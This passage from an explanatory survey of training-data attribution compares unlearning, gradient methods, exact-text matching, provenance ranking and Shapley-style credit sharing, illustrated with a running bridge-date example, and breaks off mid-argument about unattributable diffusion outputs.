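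These two expressions are equal because the Hessian and its inverse are symmetric. For example, suppose a model has two parameters, with ∇v = (2, 1), g_C = (−3, 1) and η = 0.1, and M is the identity. Unlearning the cluster moves the parameters by (−0.3, 0.1), and the score falls by 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Unlearning the response moves them by (−0.2, −0.1), and the cluster's loss rises by 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.

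### Where the symmetry breaks

Gradients change as the parameters move, so the two directions give less similar estimates as the steps become larger or more numerous. When Isonuma and Titov tried the reverse method, its accuracy rose for the first several passes over the test text and then declined. Accuracy was poor throughout when each step used only one test example.

The optimiser also matters. Adam, a close relative of AdamW, adapts its step sizes to past gradients, so M differs depending on whether the model is unlearning the cluster or the response. Plain gradient steps preserve the symmetry better because they use the same M both ways, but they gave worse estimates. On toxic text, their correlation with retraining was about −0.15 for unlearning and −0.10 for the reverse method, compared with 0.42 and 0.38 with Adam.

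The two methods differ most in how they score groups. The reverse method always scores B and C together as the sum of their individual scores, because the total loss on the pair is the loss on B plus the loss on C. Pushing the model away from the bridge's opening date would probably raise the loss on both entries, so both would rank high even though removing either one alone changes nothing. The method can't distinguish two interchangeable reference works from two that each supplied half of the answer. Unlearning can, at least in principle, because a developer can unlearn B, C and the pair in separate runs.

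Ko and colleagues compared the two directions by retraining small image classifiers. For single examples with logistic regression, the correlation was between 0.97 and 1.00 on three datasets. For 30 groups of examples with a small neural network, it was between 0.86 and 0.98. The group test was easy, though, because the share of wrong labels ranged from 0 per cent in one group to 100 per cent in another. Ko and colleagues say current theory doesn't adequately describe what happens when whole groups are added or removed.

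### Tests on language models

Isonuma and Titov tried both directions on a language model with 125 million parameters and eight pretraining datasets, such as Wikipedia, BookCorpus and Hacker News. They also retrained the model, leaving out one dataset each time. The table shows how well the estimates correlated with the retraining results when all eight datasets were the same size.

| Test text | Unlearning | Reverse method | TracIn | Influence function |
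|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic language | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.21 | −0.07 |
| Gender-biased sentences | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| False answers | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |

With datasets of unequal size, the correlations ranged from 0.25 to 0.52 for unlearning and from 0.28 to 0.39 for the reverse method. Both methods had positive correlations on every test, unlike TracIn and the influence function. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because eight datasets are very few for a correlation, and Isonuma and Titov chose their settings using the toxic-language test, which probably makes its results look better. They also measured average effects on whole test sets, not effects on single responses.

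Berdoz and colleagues applied the reverse method to single generated texts, using the two small models trained on Wikipedia abstracts and literary texts. For each text, they made two copies of the model and trained one for ten steps to make the text more likely and the other for ten steps to make it less likely. A training passage's score was the absolute difference between its losses under the two copies. They compared the method with keyword search (BM25), embedding search (Gecko) and a gradient method (TrackStar). The table again gives the percentage change in the text's probability after one training step on the top-ranked passages.

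| Method | Wikipedia, top passage | Wikipedia, top 20 | Literary, top passage | Literary, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both directions | 134 | 77 | 98 | 471 |
| BM25 | 159 | 68 | 76 | 104 |
| Gecko | 44 | 15 | 128 | 259 |
| TrackStar | 4 | 10 | 62 | 61 |

Using both copies helped somewhat. For the top three Wikipedia passages, the change was 101 per cent with both copies, compared with 83 per cent with only the copy that moved away from the text.

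This test favours the reverse method. The test trains on passages and measures the effect on the generated text, which by the symmetry above is almost the same calculation as training on the text and measuring the effect on the passages. Berdoz and colleagues therefore also removed the 20, 50 or 100 top-ranked passages for four texts from the literary model and retrained it. The loss on those texts was consistently higher after removing the passages their method chose than after removing those chosen by any competing method. This is better evidence, but it covers only four texts. The method also ranks passages by absolute value, so a passage that made the text less likely can rank as high as one that made it more likely.

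### What each direction costs

| | Unlearning clusters | Reverse method |
|---|---|---|
| Short training runs | One per cluster | One per response, or two with both directions |
| What the runs can serve | Any response | Any grouping of the documents |
| Work that remains | Score each response under every unlearned model | Calculate the loss on the training documents for each response |

For one response and a hundred clusters, the reverse method needs one or two short runs instead of a hundred. In Isonuma and Titov's pretraining experiment, unlearning one dataset took about four hours, so unlearning all eight would take about 32 hours. Unlearning one test set, as the reverse method does, took about 30 minutes. The reverse method also gives each document its own score, so an analyst can try several ways of grouping the documents without repeating the calculation.

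Unlearning each group in advance is faster when there are many responses to trace. Murata and colleagues compared this approach with an adapted version of an existing method, which unlearns each generated picture instead. The adapted method took about 29 minutes per picture. Models that had already unlearned each style took 18 seconds to score a picture, after a little over seven hours of preparation, so they were faster overall from about the eleventh picture. The adapted method also ranked the right style first for only 4.7 per cent of pictures, which is no better than guessing. This may partly reflect the adaptation, since the original method looks for single training pictures and the test sampled only 20 per style.

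For a large language model, the reverse method uses most of its compute to calculate losses on the training documents, which takes roughly a third of the compute of training on them. Calculating losses on a whole corpus with two changed copies of the model, as Berdoz and colleagues do, therefore takes about two thirds of the compute of one pass of pretraining, and the developer has to repeat it for every response. Berdoz and colleagues call this impractical for industrial models. Isonuma and Titov reduced the compute by sampling 10,000 examples from each dataset, which risks missing a few very influential ones.

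### Suppressing an answer without removing what taught it

The response score can fall even if the model hasn't lost what it learned from the cluster. Unlearning might only suppress the output, or it might damage abilities unrelated to the cluster. For example, if unlearning the cookery forum made the model worse at writing English, the bridge response would become less likely and the forum would appear to have contributed to it.

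Isonuma and Titov worried that unlearning a task with numerical answers might damage a model by stopping it from giving numerical answers to anything. To test this, they fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on four sets of questions and tested it on questions such as which number comes after 0. The sets covered two tasks, the one in the test and an unrelated one, each in two answer formats. Retraining showed that the task mattered much more than the format, and the unlearning estimates correctly ranked both relevant sets above both unrelated ones. But they also ranked the unrelated set with the matching format above the other unrelated set, while retraining put those two in the opposite order. So format somewhat affected the estimates, but not enough to hide the effect of the task.

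Both methods can also limit damage during the extra training. Murata and colleagues do this with the preservation term. Berdoz and colleagues make smaller updates to parameters that strongly affect the probability of the training text, so that the model forgets less of everything else. A developer can check for damage directly by scoring unrelated responses before and after unlearning.

Choosing how long and how strongly to make the model forget is still difficult. On CIFAR-10, agreement with retraining on the top class was 61.0 per cent after 10 passes of unlearning, 72.7 after 20 and 71.7 after 50. With a forgetting term a tenth as strong, it was 52.0 per cent. Murata and colleagues could see which settings worked because they had retrained models for comparison, but an auditor usually won't have any. One option is to tune the settings on a small model that takes little compute to retrain,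 and hope that they also work on the large one.

Murata and colleagues stress that their procedure doesn't certify that knowledge has been deleted. Knowledge that remains hidden in the model matters less for attribution than for privacy, because attribution only requires the response score to fall by the right amount. But hidden knowledge suggests that the unlearned model may differ from a retrained one in other ways. A developer could test for it by unlearning reference works B and C together, then briefly training the model on other text about the town that omits the bridge's date. If the model could then produce the date again, the unlearning had only suppressed it, since a model that had never seen B or C would have no date to recover.

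## Influence, similarity and factual support

All the methods so far try to estimate influence, meaning how much a text or cluster changed the probability of a response. Many tools for tracing an output to its sources measure something else. Some look for text that resembles the response, and others look for text that states what the response says. These relations often occur together, but each can occur without the other two. Suppose the training data in the bridge example also include these texts:

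| Text | Influence | Similarity | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shipping register that taught the model an old-fashioned way of writing dates | yes | no | no |
| A page about the bridge's paintwork that doesn't mention when it opened | no | yes | no |
| A council ledger that records the opening date in abbreviations | no | no | yes |

The register is about ships, but without it the model would be less likely to write the date in that form. The page about paintwork shares many words with the response but doesn't contain the answer, and the model can learn those words elsewhere. The ledger has the right date, but reference works B and C have it too. Removing the ledger alone therefore changes nothing, and the same is true of any single source of a widely copied fact.

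Researchers use "attribution" for both influence and support. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) defines a source as corroborative if it supports the output, and contributive if the model would have behaved differently without it. A corroborative source may contain the output's exact words, paraphrase them or logically imply them. Corroboration does not depend on the model, so the same sources would corroborate the same answer from another model.

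A contributive source has to be in the training data, and its contribution can be a change in the loss or in the answer's meaning. Worledge and colleagues illustrate the second kind with a model that gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. A source contributed to that answer if the model would have answered "At least 3,000 kilometers" without it, but not if the model would have answered "3,475,000 meters", which means the same thing. This holds even if the original wording became much less likely without the source.

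"Provenance" is ambiguous too. Here it refers to the documents that contain the information a response expresses, whether or not removing them would change the response. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), which studies models for tabular data, uses it for the recorded origin of training data and notes that this record doesn't show how a model would behave without a given example. *DebugLM* (2026) builds the record into the model by training it to associate source tags with particular data. But a model that outputs B's tag with the bridge date might have given the same date without training on B.

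### Matching exact text

The most direct way to look for similarity is to search the training data for the response's own words. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, do this for OLMo, a family of models whose developers publish the training data. For the largest model, the system searches 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens. It works in five steps:

1. Find every stretch of the response that appears word for word in the training data and isn't part of a longer match. A stretch can't run past the end of a sentence.
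2. Multiply the overall frequencies of the tokens in each stretch, and keep the stretches with the smallest products. These tend to be long or unusual. The system keeps about one for every 20 tokens in the response.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents that contain each stretch.
4. Merge overlapping stretches, and merge extracts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how well their words match the whole prompt and response, using BM25 keyword search.

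The search is fast because the index sorts every position in the training data by the text that follows it, so finding a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary. The main steps took 4.5 seconds on average for responses of about 458 tokens.

When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, the system found pages with the same words, which a user could open and check. But Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the output, or as supporting evidence or citations for it. A page can contain the same words as the output and still deny the claim, as when "the bridge opened in May" follows "it is a myth that".

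A retraining experiment gives some idea of how reliable it is to assume that matching text is likely to be influential. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token sequences that the models could complete exactly from the first 25 tokens. They then deleted every exact copy of these sequences from the training data and retrained from scratch. The new models still completed about 40 per cent of them. With a stricter filter that also deleted partial matches, this fell to about 1 per cent. Some of the remaining sequences had near-copies or shorter fragments in the data, and others were predictable, such as counting.

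Exact copies were therefore necessary for many of these completions, but not for the other 40 per cent. Deleting the copies may still have made those completions less likely without changing the model's first choice. The models had also memorised these sequences, which makes a match better evidence of influence than a short match in an ordinary response.

Exact matching also misses copies with small changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace worked well on snippets of 7 tokens. In snippets longer than 15 tokens, the new names broke the text into short pieces that many documents shared, and the true source no longer ranked first.

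### Do the documents that state a fact affect the model most?

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, compared influence with support directly. Their method, TrackStar, is a variant of the influence function. For a training text or a question with its answer, written z, it calculates

G(z) = R^(−1/2) · P · (∇L(z) / √V)

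Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, and V holds the typical squared size of each parameter's gradient, so dividing by √V stops a few parameters from dominating. P is a random projection that shortens the result to 65,536 numbers. R stands in for the Hessian and also reduces the weight of directions that all the questions share because of their common wording. A training text's score is the cosine similarity between its G and the G of the question and answer.

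Cosine similarity ignores the magnitudes of the two vectors, which stops long, irrelevant documents with large gradients from ranking high. But the score therefore doesn't estimate how large an effect removing a document would have, so adding up the scores of a cluster's documents doesn't estimate the effect of removing the cluster.

Chang and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on C4, a collection of 365 million web passages. They then searched for the texts behind 5,415 facts, such as which country Carleton College is in. They ran one search over 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences and another over all of C4, for which the stored gradients took up 87 terabytes. They measured support as the share of facts stated in at least one of their top ten texts. To measure influence, they gave the finished model one extra training step on each of the top ten texts and recorded the average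 rise in the right answer's probability.

| Texts chosen by | Wikipedia: fact found | Wikipedia: rise in probability | C4: fact found | C4: rise in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keywords) | 77% | 0.41% | 85% | 0.83% |
| Gecko (embeddings) | 79% | 0.31% | 83% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 50% | 0.90% | 52% | 2.11% |
| Known supporting sentences | all | 0.52% | – | – |

Keyword and embedding search were much better than TrackStar at finding texts that state the fact, but the texts TrackStar found had more effect on the model. Even sentences already known to state the fact raised the answer's probability less than TrackStar's texts did. Chang and colleagues note that *TRAK* reported a similar result for facts learned in fine-tuning. *TRAK* defines fact tracing as finding the examples that *cause* a model to generate a fact, but the benchmark it uses rewards methods for retrieving texts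 that *express* the fact, so a method could score badly because it measures influence well.

The influential texts that didn't state the fact often shared part of a name or supported a guess. For the claim that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top text was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. When the model had to give a man's native language, the top text gave only his birthplace, Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a sensible guess. Some results were noise. For the city where Cadillac was formed, the top text was an announcement for a podcast about comics.

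As models grew and trained for longer, the texts TrackStar ranked highest were more likely to state the fact, though a gap remained even at 8 billion parameters. Larger models may rely less on guesses from names and more on text that contains the answer.

The test may understate how much documents stating a fact matter, because it adds a training step to a model that had already been trained on C4 twice. If the model learned a fact from a document early on, training on that document again may have little effect. Chang and colleagues suspect that this happens with the most common facts. Removing every document that states the bridge's opening date could still make the answer far less likely. The test also favours gradient methods, because a gradient score roughly predicts the effect of one more training step. Even so, TrackStar doesn't always score best on it, and it did far worse than BM25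 in Berdoz and colleagues' similar test on a small model trained on Wikipedia.

### Finding the document behind an answer

Lanier, who wants chatbots to name their sources, has since co-written *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026), a study of how to find those sources. In the task, which the paper calls "pinpoint provenance", a program is given a prompt, a response and a collection of documents, and has to rank the documents by how well they support the response.

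To know the right answers, they created FakeWiki, a set of 3,537 encyclopaedia articles about invented people, places, events and concepts. Three language models wrote the articles, and the researchers removed near-duplicates and any topic that seemed to exist. Each article came with five questions that had answers of no more than five words. They also made three kinds of variant:

- Paraphrases state the same facts in different words.
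- Retro-generated documents hide the answers inside an article on an unrelated topic, for instance in a footnote.
- Anti-documents keep the topic and most of the wording but delete or change the facts needed to answer the questions.

An anti-document, like the page about the bridge's paintwork, resembles a claim without supporting it. A program that measures only similarity should rank it high, but one that measures support should not.

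Li and colleagues continued training nine open models, with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters, on the articles and variants but not the questions. They then asked each question in five ways. The clean version was the original question. For the other four, they replaced many of its main words with unrelated ones, put it in a role-play, placed irrelevant sentences before it, or turned it into an indirect prompt such as a riddle.

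The trained ranker, ScoringModel, turns a response r and a document D into lists of numbers, x_r and x_D. These come from the target model's internal state, from a text embedding, or from both. A small neural network f maps both lists into a shared space, where

s(r, D) = cos(f(x_r), f(x_D)) / τ

The constant τ is 0.05, which exaggerates small differences in similarity. Training minimises

loss = −log [ exp s(r, D⁺) / (exp s(r, D⁺) + Σ exp s(r, D⁻)) ]

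where D⁺ is a document that supports the response and the sum runs over documents D⁻ that don't. The loss falls when the right document scores higher than the wrong ones. The wrong ones include anti-documents, which push the network to learn more than topic. Li and colleagues trained it on clean questions about 80 per cent of the articles and tested it on the rest.

SteerFuse needs no such training. A language model computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, at each token, and the last of these determines the probabilities for the next token. SteerFuse starts from the idea of mixing a little of a document's average hidden state into the states from which the model predicted the answer. If this makes the answer more likely, the document counts as evidence for it. Trying this for every document would take too much computation, so SteerFuse approximates it:

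score of D = cos(Σ_i W_i, a_D)

Here a_D is the average hidden state while the model reads D, and W_i is the list of output weights for the answer's i-th token. A hidden state that points in the direction of W_i makes that token more likely. SteerFuse doesn't subtract the average weights of competing tokens, as the exact calculation would. SteerFuse then combines this score with the text similarity from SBERT, a standard embedding model.

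The table shows Recall@10, the percentage of responses for which the top ten documents include the right article or a valid variant. The baseline is the best of eleven search methods, chosen separately for each model and kind of question.

| Question | Best baseline | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Replaced words | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| Role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
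| Irrelevant text | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| Indirect | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 42.3 | 52.2 |

ScoringModel beat the baseline in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and question type. It was trained on thousands of responses with known sources and on anti-documents like those in the test, an advantage an auditor usually won't have. Like every other method tested, it failed on most indirect questions.

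SteerFuse's result is weaker evidence for the value of activations than it seems. About 96 per cent of the gain from combining the two scores came from SBERT, and on clean questions to one model, Qwen2.5-7B, SteerFuse scored exactly the same as SBERT alone. The activations helped most when the question's words had been replaced, but SteerFuse still did worse than the best baseline on those questions.

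None of these scores estimates a removal effect, and Li and colleagues don't claim that they do. They describe influence methods as answering a "complementary causal question" and warn that a high-ranked document is evidence of support, "not a definitive causal claim about model training or generation". The test counts the article behind each question as the correct source, whether or not the model needed that article to answer. SBERT would rank the documents the same way if a model not trained on FakeWiki happened to give the same answer. Even the exact version of SteerFuse changes the model's state while it answers, not its training.

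Measuring influence could also identify documents other than the original article. The models trained on the paraphrases and retro-generated documents too, so removing only the original might have little effect. An anti-document might have taught a model the name of an invented town and so made the response more likely, but the test rightly counts that document as wrong because it doesn't contain the answer.

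FakeWiki would still suit a causal test. The extra training takes only three passes over a small collection, so researchers could repeat it without an article and all its variants and measure how far the answer's probability falls. Comparing these drops with the rankings would show how often the best-supported source is also the most influential.

### Putting the text in the prompt

Another shortcut is to put a dataset's text in the prompt and see how the model's answers change. This doesn't require access to the model's parameters, so an outsider can try it on a closed model such as GPT-4. *Fast Training Dataset Attribution via In-Context Learning* (Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2024) is based on the idea that a model's answers change less if the model has already learned from the dataset.

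One of their two methods compares answers with different combinations of datasets in the prompt. The other treats the model as a mixture of a general model and an imagined specialist for each dataset. For an answer y, it assumes

p(y) = π_0 · p_0(y) + Σ_k π_k · p_k(y)

p(y with text from dataset k) = π_0 · p_0(y) + (1 − π_0) · p_k(y)

Here p_0 is the general model's probability for the answer, p_k is the probability from the specialist in dataset k, and π_k is the dataset's share of the credit. The program takes the left-hand sides for many yes/no questions and searches for the shares that fit best. Many solutions fit, so it favours equal shares unless the answers are evidence for unequal ones. Fotouhi and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture isn't fully realistic and can't represent datasets that work in combination.

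This can go wrong in the bridge example if the model gives the same answers whether the prompt contains text from reference work B, reference work C or cookery forum D. Under the second equation, all three specialists are then identical. The program can't determine their separate shares, and because it favours equal shares, it gives the forum as much credit as each reference work.

Fotouhi and colleagues tested four models on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions that the models had probably trained on, and on FakeQ, an altered version that they couldn't have trained on. BoolQ scored between 0.48 and 0.63, depending on the model and method. FakeQ scored between 0.28 and 0.46, although its removal effect is exactly zero because it was never in the training data. Part of the score therefore seems to reflect how well a text fits the questions.

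The fine-tuning test is more convincing, because the text stayed the same and only the training changed. With the mixture method, a dataset of questions about the 2024 Olympics, which were new to the models, scored 0.16 for a model called Bloomz before it was fine-tuned on them and 0.85 afterward. The method can apparently detect that a model has learned from a dataset, but a score of 0.4 on its own doesn't show whether the model has.

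Jiao, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of In-Context Probing for Data Attribution*, compared prompting with gradient-based attribution. The two methods agreed well on which training data were influential when the task resembled the training data in type and content. Models fine-tuned on data chosen by either method also performed about equally well. Prompting is therefore a plausible way to predict which short, relevant texts would help a model if a developer added them to its training, but it doesn't show the effect of removing text the model has already learned from.

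The amount of text is another limit. Fotouhi and colleagues retrieved three passages from each dataset and cut the text to 2,000 characters, even though some datasets had more than a million samples. A reference work's entry on the bridge would fit, but a few notices can't represent all of archive A, from which the model learned its style. A model can also copy a date from a page in its prompt, even if training on that page once would not have taught it the date.

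## Sharing credit among clusters that overlap

In the bridge example, the removal effects of the four clusters add up to 2, but together the clusters raise the response score by 8. The missing 6 comes from the opening date, which the model can learn from either reference work, B or C.

Philosophers of causation call this overdetermination. In a standard example, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. If a cause must be something without which the result would not have happened, neither shot caused his death, which is hard to believe. In the 1980s, the legal scholar Richard Wright defended a different test, known as NESS, which counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the result. Both shots pass this test. B and C also pass, because either one is enough to teach the date when combined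 with the rest of the training procedure, but the cookery forum fails.

Removal effects can also add up to more than the clusters' combined contribution. Suppose cluster E contains only the fact that the bridge opened on the day of a coronation, and cluster F contains the date of the coronation. If the model needs both facts to work out the answer, removing either cluster lowers the score by 6. The two effects add up to 12, although the pair contributed only 6.

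An interaction term distinguishes the two cases:

interaction = v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither)

For B and C this is 6 − 6 − 6 + 0 = −6, and for E and F it is 6 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 6. A value of zero means the two clusters' combined effect equals the sum of their separate effects.

### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a jointly produced total. Applied to training data, it adds the clusters one at a time and credits each with the rise in score when it joins. Wührl and colleagues ask whether a fiction dataset is worth less if the training data already include another one, and in this procedure the answer depends on which comes first. The Shapley value therefore averages over every possible order:

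φ_C = average over all orders of [v(earlier clusters and C) − v(earlier clusters)]

In the bridge example, A adds 2 wherever it comes in the order. B adds 6 if it comes before C and nothing if it comes after, so it adds 3 on average, as does C. D never adds anything. The values are 2, 3, 3 and 0, which add up to 8.

The Shapley value also gives 3 each to E and F, because each adds 6 only if it comes after the other. So it can't distinguish two interchangeable sources from two that have an effect only together. An auditor who wants to know which case applies also needs the interaction term.

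### The axioms as claims about responsibility

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms. Wang, Mittal and colleagues argue in *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) that this uniqueness removes the ambiguity about which attribution framework to use, but that follows only if the axioms are right for the question.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Null player | A cluster that adds nothing to any combination gets no credit |
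| Symmetry | Two clusters that add the same amount to every combination get equal credit |
| Linearity | If a score is the sum of two scores, so is the credit |
| Efficiency | The credits add up to the total |

The null player axiom is hard to dispute, but few clusters are null players, since almost any text teaches an untrained model something. Suppose the score started from an untrained model, and any one of the four clusters were enough to teach it basic English, worth 40 points. Those points would be split equally, adding 10 to each cluster's credit, and the cookery forum would have nearly as much credit as the reference works. The bridge example avoids this by measuring the score above that of a model trained on everything except the four clusters. A Shapley value is therefore hard to interpret unless the analyst states which data are always present.

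The symmetry axiom is reasonable for measuring influence but not for assigning authorship. If C copied the date from B, most people would call B the source, yet the two get equal credit. The axiom also doesn't account for the order of the actual training run, where the model might have learned the date from B before it reached C.

Linearity suits log-probabilities, because the log-probability of two sentences is the log-probability of the first plus that of the second given the first. It suits harm less well, because two halves of a set of dangerous instructions may each be harmless. Responsibility for the whole then isn't the sum of responsibility for the halves.

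The axioms also don't determine which score to use. In the bridge example, the archive gets 25 per cent of the credit for the log-probability and each reference work gets 37.5 per cent. If the score is the probability itself, the archive gets 58 per cent and each reference work gets 21 per cent. The effects of style and date on the probability multiply, so the archive adds far more to it once the model has learned the date.

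The efficiency axiom requires the shares of responsibility to add up to a fixed total. That makes sense for dividing money, but the two gunmen are each fully guilty of the murder. Wang and colleagues mention research that drops the axiom on the grounds that many uses in machine learning don't need it.

### Gaining credit by copying

Efficiency also lets an owner gain credit by copying a cluster. If B's owner adds an identical cluster under another name, the three redundant clusters get 2 each, so the owner's credit rises from 3 to 4 and C's falls from 3 to 2. With nine identical clusters, the owner would get 5.4 of the 6.

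*A Marketplace for Data* (2018) gives a similar example, in which one of two equal sellers copies her data once and her share rises from a half to two thirds. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) tested this on a model that classified digits. An honest party supplied 0s and 8s, while another supplied 2s and 8s and then submitted up to four more copies of the same data. With each copy, the copier's combined Shapley value rose and the honest party's fell. A party can also gain by splitting its data among several names, which Lee and colleagues call a "shell company attack".

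The Banzhaf value is a possible alternative. It gives equal weight to every combination of the other clusters, as if a coin toss decided whether to include each one. In the bridge example, it equals both the Shapley value and the datamodel weights at p = 0.5, but it responds differently to copying:

| Identical clusters held by B's owner | Shapley: owner | Shapley: C | Banzhaf: owner | Banzhaf: C |
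|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.75 |

Under the Banzhaf value, the owner gains nothing from one copy and loses from more. But C loses even more than under the Shapley value, even though C hasn't changed. The Banzhaf values also don't add up to a fixed total. After one copy they sum to 6.5, and rescaling them to divide a fixed amount lets the owner gain from copying again, raising the owner's share from 37.5 to 46 per cent.

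The Banzhaf value also penalises redundancy that nobody created to gain credit. Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) compared the Shapley and Banzhaf values on a map with 50 customers and 20 possible facility sites in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*. Sites with many customers nearby tended to have high Shapley values, while high Banzhaf values more often went to sites that also had few other possible sites nearby.

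Another advantage of the Banzhaf value is stability. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) found that randomness in training made repeated runs of the same valuation method rank the data inconsistently. With models trained by stochastic gradient descent, the Banzhaf value did better than the Shapley value and leave-one-out removal at detecting bad data and weighting examples.

### Estimating Shapley values with less computation

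An exact Shapley value for 24 clusters requires a score for every combination of them, or about 16.8 million training sets. A common shortcut, which *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) describes for single examples, is to add data in random orders and stop each time further additions make almost no difference. This can stop too early if two clusters affect the score only when both are present, because the second may add a lot after many clusters that added nothing. *SurrogateSHAP* (2026) uses a proxy to avoid retraining a text-to-image model for each combination of contributors, such as artists or brands. It divides credit for a property of a whole collection of images, so it doesn't explain a single output. FlexOlmo's experts can be switched off in any combination, so it doesn't need these shortcuts.

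Wang and colleagues divide the credit during a single training run. At each step, they consider how the response score would have changed if the update had used only some of the documents in the batch. They divide the change among the batch's documents by Shapley's rule, then add up each document's credit over all steps. Because a single step changes the model only slightly, a short formula approximates the result:

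credit of document z ≈ −η · ∇v · g_z + ½ · η² · g_z · H_v G

Here g_z is the gradient of the loss on z, G is the sum of these gradients over the batch, and H_v is the Hessian of the response score. The first term is the TracIn score, calculated at every step, and it doesn't depend on the other documents. The second term splits the interaction of each pair of documents in the batch equally between the two. Near-copies of z in the same batch usually lower its credit.

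But the formula misses interactions between batches, and the bridge entries in B and C would almost always be in different batches. If the model learned the date from B's entry at step 10,000 and retained it, C's entry at step 50,000 would change the model little. B would get most of the 6, or C would if the order were reversed. So the method describes what happened in one run, whereas retraining would give each reference work 3. Wang and colleagues present this focus on a single run as an advantage, and it may be more useful to an auditor with one deployed model.

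They tested the method on GPT-2 small, an older language model, trained on text from 16 kinds of sources. Using only the first term took about as long as ordinary training, and using both took about twice as long. For a mathematical text, scientific papers from arXiv received far more credit than their share of the data would suggest. General web pages helped at first, but their credit soon turned negative and then settled near zero.

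In another test, GPT-4 wrote new versions of a training document, and the researchers ranked about 320,000 training documents by their contribution to each version. When a version shared only the document's topic, the original's average rank was about 142 with both terms, 146 with the first term alone, 292 with an influence function and 20,917 with keyword search. The interaction term made little difference here. About 16 per cent of the training documents had negative credit with both terms, and retraining without them reached the same loss in about 25 per cent fewer steps. This result supports using the method to find unhelpful data, but it doesn't test how the method divides credit among redundant clusters.

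*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out that the method needs the text it will score to be available before training starts. This is another obstacle for auditors, because a chatbot's response doesn't exist at that point. Wang and colleagues suggest using saved checkpoints instead, which adds another approximation.

### Influence as a distribution

Another approach is to look at how all the training data influences an output before reducing that influence to shares. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, did this for GPT-Neo 1.3B, a language model they fine-tuned on questions and answers from Natural Questions. They used 1,000 unique records and 100 groups of five near-duplicates. Each group contained an original record and four versions with one token of the answer changed. They trained 1,000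 models, each on a random half of these 1,500 records, and measured how much including each record lowered the loss on every record, including itself.

| | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of a record on itself | 1.410 | 0.495 |
| Largest influence divided by second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |
| Similarity of the model's answer to the original (BLEU, 0 to 1) | 0.070 | 0.363 |

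The model reproduced records with near-duplicates much more closely than those without, although each had only about a third as much influence on itself. Someone who looked only at the effect of removing each record would think the model had memorised the records with near-duplicates less. The second row shows the difference, because a ratio near 1 means another record had almost as much influence.

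The copies weren't perfect substitutes. If any one of the five had been enough, each would have mattered only when the other four were absent, which happens in one in 16 training sets, so its influence would have been a sixteenth of what it would have been alone.

Meeus and colleagues also trained 1,000 image classifiers on random subsets of 20,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Among photographs with above-average influence on themselves, those with the lowest ratios had near-duplicates in the training data. However, a low ratio doesn't prove redundancy, because E and F would also have equal influence even though neither can replace the other.

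### Measuring how replaceable a source is

Lanier's proposal to measure fungibility alongside influence addresses the same problem. On Inner Cosmos, he imagined someone asking for a picture of a cat playing the banjo. The system might have used one particular cat, but it "really could have been any cat", and he thinks an honest list of sources should make that clear. He gives no formula. The following one is this author's own suggestion:

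replaceability of C = 1 − (removal effect of C) / (the most that C adds to any combination of the other clusters)

It is 0 if nothing else in the training data can replace the cluster's effect on the output and 1 if other clusters can replace all of it.

| Cluster | Shapley value | Removal effect | Most it can add | Replaceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| B or C | 3 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
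| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| E or F | 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

This separates B from E, even though they have the same Shapley value. Intermediate values are possible too. If C gave the date less clearly and was worth only 4 on its own, removing B would lower the score by 2, and B's replaceability would be 1 − 2/6 = 0.67.

When there are many clusters, finding the largest contribution over all combinations takes too many runs, and noise would inflate the estimate. For redundant clusters, a developer could instead compare two datamodels, one fitted on runs that include few clusters and the other on runs that include most. B's weight is 5.4 when each cluster has a 10 per cent chance of inclusion and 0.6 when the chance is 90 per cent. Using these weights in place of the two effects gives a replaceability of 0.89. The measure also depends on the rest of the training data, so a rival could make a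 unique source look replaceable by copying it.

### Outputs with no responsible cluster

Sometimes every source is replaceable. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, a study in *Nature Communications*, argue that many generated images can't be traced to any single picture, person or artist in the training data. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

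1. A cluster is responsible for an output only if the output would have been different without it.
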